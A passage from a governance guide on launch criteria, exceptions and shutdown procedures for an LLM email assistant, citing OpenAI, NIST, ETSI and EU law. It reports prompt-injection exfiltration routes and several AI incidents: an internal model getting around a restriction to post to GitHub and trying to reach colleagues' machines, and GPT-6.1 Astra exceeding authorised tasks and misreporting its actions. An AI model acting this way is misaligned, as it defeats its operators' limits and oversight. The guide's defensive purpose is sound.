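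On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to Plus users in supported regions and to Pro users in the countries it had left out, according to Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes*. Dots could also sign in to supported websites with the user's approval. A staged release alone is not evidence that a developer found a safety problem. OpenAI doesn't explain the original regional limits in its notes, and they could have had more to do with local law or computing capacity than with prompt injection.

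### Lockdown Mode and "Elevated Risk" labels

By early 2026, several ChatGPT features were live with weaknesses that OpenAI knew about. OpenAI described prompt injection as an open challenge for the agent in Atlas. Johann Rehberger reported in 2024 that untrusted content could plant memories in ChatGPT, and he noted in Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* that it still could.

OpenAI gave cautious customers a way to switch off many of these features rather than withdrawing them. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 13 February 2026) announced an optional setting for people such as executives and security staff. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages, so its browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The mode also disables or limits Deep Research, Agent Mode, file downloads, live connections to other services,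 and images in answers, the route EchoLeak used to leak data.

Lockdown Mode mostly works by giving the model far fewer ways to send data out. A stored web page can still contain hostile instructions, and the model might still follow them. The main gap is that administrators can keep chosen apps available for important work, and the model could send data out through any of them that can send messages.

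OpenAI said it disabled some features entirely in Lockdown Mode where it couldn't provide "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety". People who leave the mode off therefore use those features without such guarantees. OpenAI thinks most users don't need the mode and should be free to accept the risk in return for a more useful product. In June it extended the mode to personal accounts, again as an option.

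By default, the risky features are available and the protection is off. A security team will probably know to turn the protection on, but someone who has never heard of prompt injection won't.

OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels warn users but don't block any part of the attack path. They appear beside certain settings in ChatGPT, Atlas and the coding tool Codex, such as the one that gives Codex internet access, and describe what will change, what might go wrong and when the access is appropriate. OpenAI will remove a label once it decides that its safeguards are good enough for general use, but the announcement gives no criterion for that decision. OpenAI takes a similar approach to "site tools", which let ChatGPT use functions that a web page provides. It warns that these tools bring new risks of prompt injection and data theft, and asks the user's permission for each site.

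A label works best when the person who reads it is the one who would be harmed. If the helpdesk company put the same label in the bicycle shop's settings, the manager would read it, but Anna, whose address was at risk, would not see it.

OpenAI didn't present Lockdown Mode as a response to any particular attack, though the reports from 2024 and 2025 make a connection likely. Asana took its whole feature offline after its 2025 leak, but it could fix the bug in days. OpenAI has no complete fix for prompt injection, so if it had done the same, it might have had to keep Deep Research offline for years. That gave OpenAI a commercial reason not to withdraw Deep Research entirely, but it doesn't reduce the remaining risk.

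### When an internal model posted to GitHub

Developers sometimes hold back a whole model. Unlike a feature launch, this decision concerns how the model behaves across many tasks, but it involves some of the same choices.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that can work on one problem for very long periods. OpenAI had given it to staff for limited, monitored use. While working on a public benchmark for training small language models quickly, the model found an improvement to the training method. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them on GitHub, getting around a restriction that should have kept it off the internet.

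The benchmark's instructions were ordinary text that happened to conflict with what OpenAI wanted, not an attack. This is another reason to leave the cause out of a launch blocker. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The content was harmless, but if it had included a customer list, OpenAI could not have taken that back either.

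After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that tracks the whole task and can pause it. Approving actions one at a time hadn't been enough, because each step could look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the overall result.

OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. One was a failed attempt to access other employees' machines without a good reason, which a stricter reviewer might not have called minor. OpenAI also notes that the model doesn't necessarily repeat its earlier misbehaviour in a replay, so a replay without misbehaviour may be partly due to chance.

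OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This is encouraging, but the evidence is OpenAI's own account and covers a short period. The limited release helped OpenAI find failures that its earlier tests had missed, but those failures also reached people outside the company who read the GitHub submission and weren't part of the trial.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

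On 28 September 2026, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back, and didn't always accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

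According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the new model had also become better at persisting when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The support assistant could present the same choice. A model that keeps trying after the record search returns nothing will solve more customers' problems, but it will also test its restrictions more often.

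Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original Wall Street Journal report didn't name the evaluations. Outsiders therefore can't check how far short the model fell, or whether OpenAI had set the passing threshold before it saw the results. Press reports also discussed the decision alongside other OpenAI incidents that summer. Those incidents may have made OpenAI more cautious, but Jain's stated reasons were about this model's test results. OpenAI said a different model was involved in a 20 September incident, in which an agent reached a public chatbot from a training run that should have been offline.

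The decision held back only GPT-6.1 Astra. The next day, OpenAI began releasing a related model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and launched dots on the older GPT-6 Astra. Another related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, followed on 26 October. GPT-6.1 Astra had not appeared in ChatGPT's release notes by 30 October.

A laboratory can't know every tool that customers will connect to a general-purpose model, so withholding the model may be its only reliable restriction. The helpdesk company knows which tools its assistant has, so if a new model kept exceeding its instructions, the company could stay with the old one or let the new one write drafts without giving it the mail tool.

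## Who sets the criteria, who can grant an exception, and when are they reviewed?

The helpdesk company should be able to show that it set its blockers before it saw any test results, because a team that writes its criteria in the last week before launch can easily choose ones its product already meets. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI set its blockers for GPT-6.1 Astra before it saw test results.

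### From the first design to the next review

The company should write the blockers, and the tests for whether each one applies, while it is still designing the support assistant. The product manager and the security lead can draft them, and should also ask people who would bear the risk. The Generative AI Profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) suggests asking stakeholder communities which uses are unacceptable. For example, a dentist might think of the risk of confusing two patients with the same name sooner than an engineer would.

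The chief executive then names a risk owner, who is accountable for the harm if the assistant leaks a record. OpenAI advises companies to record an accountable owner for every agent they run. The operations director would be a good choice, because she deals with the complaints and has the budget to fix their causes. The product manager would be a poor choice if his bonus depends on launching by December. A committee of six would be worse, because each member could assume that another was monitoring the risk.

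ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, recommends using independent security testers with relevant skills but doesn't require it.

The reviewer needs the power to stop the launch, but only for a stated blocker. If she finds that one applies, the launch stops, and neither the product manager nor the operations director can overrule her. If she has a concern that no blocker covers, she takes it to the operations director, who can add one. If any concern were enough to stop the launch, a cautious reviewer could delay the assistant indefinitely by raising new objections, and the company would soon stop consulting her.

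If no blocker applies, the operations director decides whether to launch. She signs a record of the evidence for each blocker and the smaller risks she has accepted. After launch, the on-call engineer monitors the assistant and can switch it off without asking anyone. Both the operations director and the reviewer must approve switching it back on. The rules make stopping easier than restarting because wrongly leaving the assistant on could expose another patient, while an unnecessary shutdown would slow replies for a few hours.

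An engineer who knows that the search filter doesn't work also needs a way to report it without going through the product manager. NIST suggests protecting whistleblowers who reasonably believe that their organisation is breaking the law or endangering the public.

Few companies publish who can stop a launch. GitLab, which makes software for programming teams, comes fairly close. Its *AI Security Working Group* (2025) names three executive sponsors, two from security and one from AI engineering. The group's goals include having automated checks block any proposed code change that falls short of GitLab's security standards for AI. Pressure to launch wouldn't change the result of such a check. But the checks would cover code changes, not the finished feature, and the charter names nobody with the authority to stop a release.

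A company with five employees may not have enough people for separate roles. It could hire an outside tester and agree in writing not to launch while the tester reports that a blocking risk remains.

### Why the criteria should come before the tests

By the last week before launch, the company has booked the advertising and a salesman has promised the assistant to a chain of bicycle shops, so the consequences of a delay are specific. The leak is still hypothetical, and no dental patient is in the meeting to object. Someone will suggest that a failed test was unrealistic, and may be right, but nobody will look as hard for faults in the tests that the assistant passed.

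A team can also pass by repeating the test. If each attack has a 1% chance of success, a run of 100 independent attempts will have no successful attacks 37% of the time. If the team can find a reason to discard bad runs and keep the best of three, its chance of getting a clean run rises to about 75% without any improvement to the assistant. The criteria should therefore fix the number of runs and define what makes a run invalid.

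EU law requires providers of AI systems that it classes as high-risk to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", according to the European Commission's *Article 9*.

Early criteria can still be wrong. The first version of the second blocker would have missed an order sent to the wrong John Smith. The company should be able to make a blocker stricter at any time. If a blocker is too strict, the company can revise it for the next release and, if the current release can't be delayed, grant an exception for it. Rewriting the blocker after a failed test would leave no record that the assistant had failed.

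### NIST's actions on approving and halting a system

The Generative AI Profile turns NIST's general principles into numbered suggestions. GV stands for Govern and MG for Manage, two of the framework's four functions.

| Action | What NIST suggests | What the helpdesk company could do |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-002 | Set minimum thresholds and review them as part of "go/no-go" approval | Hold the launch until all three blockers are cleared |
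| GV-1.3-006 | Re-evaluate risk tolerance to account for unacceptable risks | Ask again which harms it can bear after a serious leak elsewhere |
| GV-1.3-007 | Devise a plan to halt development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk | Write the switch-off procedure before launch |
| GV-1.7-001 | Make sure systems can be deactivated when necessary | Give the engineer on call a switch that works |
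| GV-3.2-001 | Use independent evaluations in proportion to the risk | Pay for outside testing of search, sending and memory |
| MG-2.4-002 | Escalate incidents that meet the criteria for deactivation | Telephone the operations director at any hour |
| MG-2.4-004 | Set specific criteria for deactivation and review them regularly | Switch off record search after one confirmed leak between businesses |

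NIST tags each action with the risks it is meant to address. GV-1.3-002 is tagged for weapons information, confabulation (false statements made confidently), and dangerous or hateful content, but not for privacy or security. A team that filtered the list by "data privacy" would miss it, even though the action applies equally well to a leaked dental record.

### What a sound exception contains

An exception lets the company launch while a blocker still applies. It should include a named owner, a reason, a compensating control (a substitute for the missing safeguard), an expiry date, and a condition for withdrawing it early. The operations director can request an exception, but the chief executive should be the one to grant it, with the reviewer's written opinion attached.

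NIST lists four responses to a risk: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept it. For risks above the organisation's tolerance, action MG-1.3-001 leaves out acceptance. An exception is therefore sound only if the compensating control brings the harm back within tolerance, even though the blocker's wording still applies. A blocker has to be simple enough to check, so its wording will sometimes cover a harmless case.

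The table compares two requests.

| | Messages to the courier | One search index for every business |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker that still holds | Customers' addresses go to an outside company without staff approving each message | A cyclist can receive a dental record, because no code checks which business it belongs to |
| Owner | Operations director | Operations director |
| Reason | The courier's new booking system is six weeks away | A chain of bicycle shops will sign if it gets the assistant by December |
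| Compensating control | Code fixes the courier's email address and fills in only the customer's name, address and order number, once staff have marked the parcel ready | The prompt forbids mentioning other businesses, and a second model checks replies |
| Who bears the remaining risk | Customers who gave the shop their address for delivery | Patients of dental practices with no connection to the chain |
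| Expiry | Six weeks after launch | "When the filter is ready" |
| Condition for withdrawal | A message contains anything else, or the courier reports a breach | A patient complains |
| Decision | Grant | Refuse |

The courier needs the address to deliver the bicycle, and the model doesn't choose who receives the message or what it contains. A stranger who manipulated the assistant would gain nothing through these messages. Staff approval would add little, since every message contains the same three fields.

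The second request also has an owner and a reason, but its compensating control depends on two models that the same email could confuse, and its withdrawal condition applies only after a patient has suffered an irreversible loss. The chain's manager might offer to sign a waiver, but he can accept risks only for his own business, not for dental patients, who don't know that the assistant exists. Insurance wouldn't help the patients much either, because it would transfer the company's costs to an insurer while leaving the record in the cyclist's inbox.

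The company could instead give the chain a separate index that contains only the chain's records. That would remove the path to the dental records, so the chain's launch wouldn't need an exception to this blocker.

Code should enforce the expiry date by switching off the courier messages after six weeks. A busy team may ignore a reminder, and the exception will then become permanent. The company can renew an exception if the courier is late, but someone has to justify it again. By the third renewal, the company should probably fix the problem or revise the blocker.

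OpenAI says operators should know which boundary blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. Writing down that evidence in advance discourages requests like the one for the shared index, because the team knows that a customer's deadline won't justify an exception.

The reviewer should also look at all the current exceptions together. An exception that lets the assistant save free text and another that lets it email a supplier could be harmless separately, but together they might let a stranger plant instructions in the saved text for the assistant to follow when it emails the supplier.

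The company has to tell its customers about the risks it has accepted. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023), written for the US privacy group EPIC, summarises NIST's advice on managing AI risks. The advice includes recording which residual risks an organisation has accepted, transferred or barely mitigated, and disclosing residual risks to the relevant organisations further down the supply chain. The bicycle shop can then decide whether it wants the courier messages.

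### What should trigger another review

A launch decision covers the assistant as it was on that day. OpenAI advises companies to review an agent again when it gains new tools, data access, autonomy or execution environments (the places where its software runs) that could change its impact. The helpdesk company should add three triggers for review that can occur even if it changes nothing.

| Trigger | Example | What to check again |
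|---|---|---|
| New tool | The assistant can issue refunds | Combinations with the old tools, and notes saved before the change |
| New data access | Search now covers staff calendars | Who could receive the new data, and how |
| More autonomy | Replies to new enquirers no longer need approval | The worst effect the assistant can complete alone |
| New execution environment | The software moves to another cloud provider | Limits on outgoing traffic, and separation between businesses |
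| Model update | The supplier replaces the rented model | Every result that depended on the old model's behaviour |
| Incident | A cyclist receives someone else's order | The control that failed, and others built the same way |
| New attack research | Someone hides instructions in calendar invitations | Whether the same path exists in the assistant |

ETSI sets a lower threshold for reassessing risks. Its standard requires companies to address the security risks of any new or updated setting, and it recommends keeping a log of changes to system prompts. Not every change needs a full review. If a minor change, such as rewording the assistant's sign-off, took three weeks of meetings, engineers would start describing larger changes as minor. A short checklist could identify changes that affect what the assistant can read, save or send, or who can influence it, and only those would go to the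 reviewer.

Model updates are awkward because the helpdesk company doesn't control them. ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new version that needs fresh security testing. It also says suppliers should help their customers prepare, for example by offering preview access and letting them choose which version of a model to use. The company should require this help when it picks a supplier, so that it can test the new model while the old one is still answering email.

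The company should name someone to read new research on attacks and set a deadline for testing them. If a researcher finds a new attack on the company's rented model, as Rehberger did on Claude Code, an engineer might have two working days to try it on the assistant. If the attack gets past the model but is blocked by the mail tool's fixed recipient list, the company can add it to the tests and keep the feature running. If it gets a customer's data out, the company should switch off the affected function that day.

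The company also needs to schedule regular reviews, because ten changes that each looked too small to review may add up to a different product. Article 9 of the AI Act requires "regular systematic review" for high-risk systems but doesn't specify an interval. Every six months seems reasonable for an assistant whose tools rarely change, with more frequent reviews in its first year.

### What has to be ready before anyone can switch it off

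At 30,000 emails a day, the assistant sends about 1,250 replies an hour. If the engineer has to find out at three in the morning who is allowed to stop it, hundreds more could go out before he gets an answer.

Stopping the program isn't enough. OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave another service holding a valid access token (a temporary digital key), while revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. The mail server might also have a queue of replies that the assistant wrote before the engineer intervened. A workable procedure would be:

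1. Stop the assistant from sending messages and saving notes, and hold the outgoing queue.
2. Revoke its access to the records and the mail server, and check that the old tokens no longer work.
3. Copy the logs, saved notes and current settings before anyone repairs anything.
4. Send incoming email to the businesses' own staff.
5. Find out whose data left, and tell the businesses concerned.
6. Restore a version that the company knows was sound, including a clean copy of the saved notes.

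Separate switches for search, sending and memory make it easier to decide to turn something off. If the only switch turns off everything for every business, the engineer may hesitate until he is certain, which could take hours. He is more likely to act quickly if he can turn off only the saved notes.

The fourth step may be the hardest. Answering 100 emails a day at three minutes each takes five hours, and a bicycle shop that stopped employing someone to do it last year can't suddenly find the time. According to Winters and Fergusson's summary, NIST advises regularly reviewing plans for backup systems. A modest backup for the shop would be an automatic reply saying that answers will take two days, with urgent messages going to the manager's phone.

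The company should practise all of this. ETSI requires companies to create, test and maintain plans for incidents and recovery. OpenAI recommends drills before an agent gets broad autonomy, including one for a compromised capability and one for an attempted transfer of sensitive data. A drill should measure how long messages keep going out after the feature is switched off, because greying out the button may not stop the queue.

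Somebody also has to notice the problem, which took AISI three days in its July incident. Software can help with the clearest cases. If a record labelled "dental practice" appears in the bicycle shop's prompt, the software should immediately stop sending for the shop and wake the engineer. OpenAI would limit automatic responses to small, pre-approved steps like these and leave serious or ambiguous incidents to people.

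Restarting the assistant needs criteria too. The company should know why the leak happened, have fixed the cause, and have repeated the test that would have caught it. A lack of new complaints shouldn't count, because an assistant that is switched off doesn't generate any.

### Where the law limits the company's choice

A chief executive can waive her own company's rules but not the law. Three EU laws matter if the helpdesk company has customers in the EU.

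Article 9 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires that the residual risk from each hazard of a high-risk system, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those it can't eliminate. The article sets no numerical limit, and in practice the provider is the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable. But the provider must document its risk management, so an authority could later disagree.

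These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in sensitive areas, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. They will apply to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by 2 August 2028, the last date in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

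Answering email about brake repairs is on neither list, so the support assistant probably isn't high-risk. But it could become high-risk without any change to its code if, for example, the bicycle shop used it to rank emailed job applications from mechanics. That would be using it for employment decisions, so a new use should also trigger a review. According to the European Commission, the Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. They generally require a system that talks to people to make clear that it is an AI, which gives the company another condition to meet before launch.

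The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. An organisation must assess the effect on people before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put them at high risk. If the assessment shows a high risk that the organisation can't sufficiently reduce, Article 36 requires it to consult the data protection regulator before starting. The regulator normally has up to eight weeks to give written advice, can take six more in complex cases, and can prohibit the processing. The duty to consult falls on the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which here is usually the dental practice. The helpdesk company must help with the assessment, but its exception form can't replace the consultation.

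After a leak, the GDPR also requires the helpdesk company to tell the dental practice without undue delay. The practice then has 72 hours from becoming aware of the leak to notify the regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to patients is high, the practice must normally tell them too. The switch-off procedure therefore needs an up-to-date contact for every business. Proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation when White & Case wrote about them, so the company should check these rules again before launch.

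The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to a legal launch blocker. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers may make products with digital elements available only "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", on the basis of a risk assessment. Since 11 September 2026, they have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The Act covers software supplied as a product and the remote services that product needs to work. It generally doesn't cover a service used only through a website, so the helpdesk company may come under the Act only if it offers an app.

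This rule is more plausibly read as covering what an attacker could do to the particular product, which is also the test the company uses for its blockers. A literal reading might ban every LLM that reads email, because prompt injection is a known weakness. Under the narrower reading, an app whose assistant will send out the customer list by email on request has a known exploitable vulnerability, but an app with the same model and fixed recipients might not. Until regulators or courts settle the point, a company that has cleared its blockers with enforced controls will have the better argument that it complies.

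### Strict or flexible criteria?

The case for flexible criteria is that rules written in advance can't anticipate everything. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the European Commission's original approach to acceptable risk unworkable and argued for amendments that would let providers consider what is reasonable and weigh costs against benefits. The final Act went partway towards this view. It replaced a requirement to reduce risks "as far as possible", which could have justified almost any expense, with one to reduce them as far as technically feasible. That gives companies more room for judgement, but also more to argue about when they are under pressure.

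Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards it plans as its models become more capable, used to include a pledge to pause model development if those safeguards weren't adequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 doesn't include that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

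The argument for the change was that if one developer stops while its rivals continue with weaker safeguards, the dangerous model may arrive anyway, and the more careful developer will have less influence over what happens next. The objection, which Transformer headlined *The end of voluntary pauses*, is that the new condition removes the commitment when it would matter most. The policy no longer requires a developer to pause when a rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to launch early is greatest. Each company also judges for itself how large its lead is.

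Both arguments have some force. A pledge that a company will abandon under pressure may be worse than no pledge, because other people rely on it. Anthropic also announced the change instead of quietly granting itself an exception. But publishing a risk report doesn't reduce the risk it describes, and readers can't make Anthropic stop.

The argument from competition is much weaker for the support assistant. Another laboratory's dangerous model could harm people who have never dealt with either company, so a pause by one laboratory might not protect them. But the dental records are on the helpdesk company's own servers, so delaying the assistant keeps them out of strangers' inboxes whatever its rivals release. A dental practice might lose patience and move its records to a rival whose assistant leaks more, which would leave its patients worse off. The company could reduce that danger by offering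 the practice a version that answers general questions without access to records.

The company can therefore keep its three blockers strict and use judgement where mistakes are easy to correct. If the £50 limit on refund promises turns out to be too low, the shop can raise it on Monday and lower it again on Friday.
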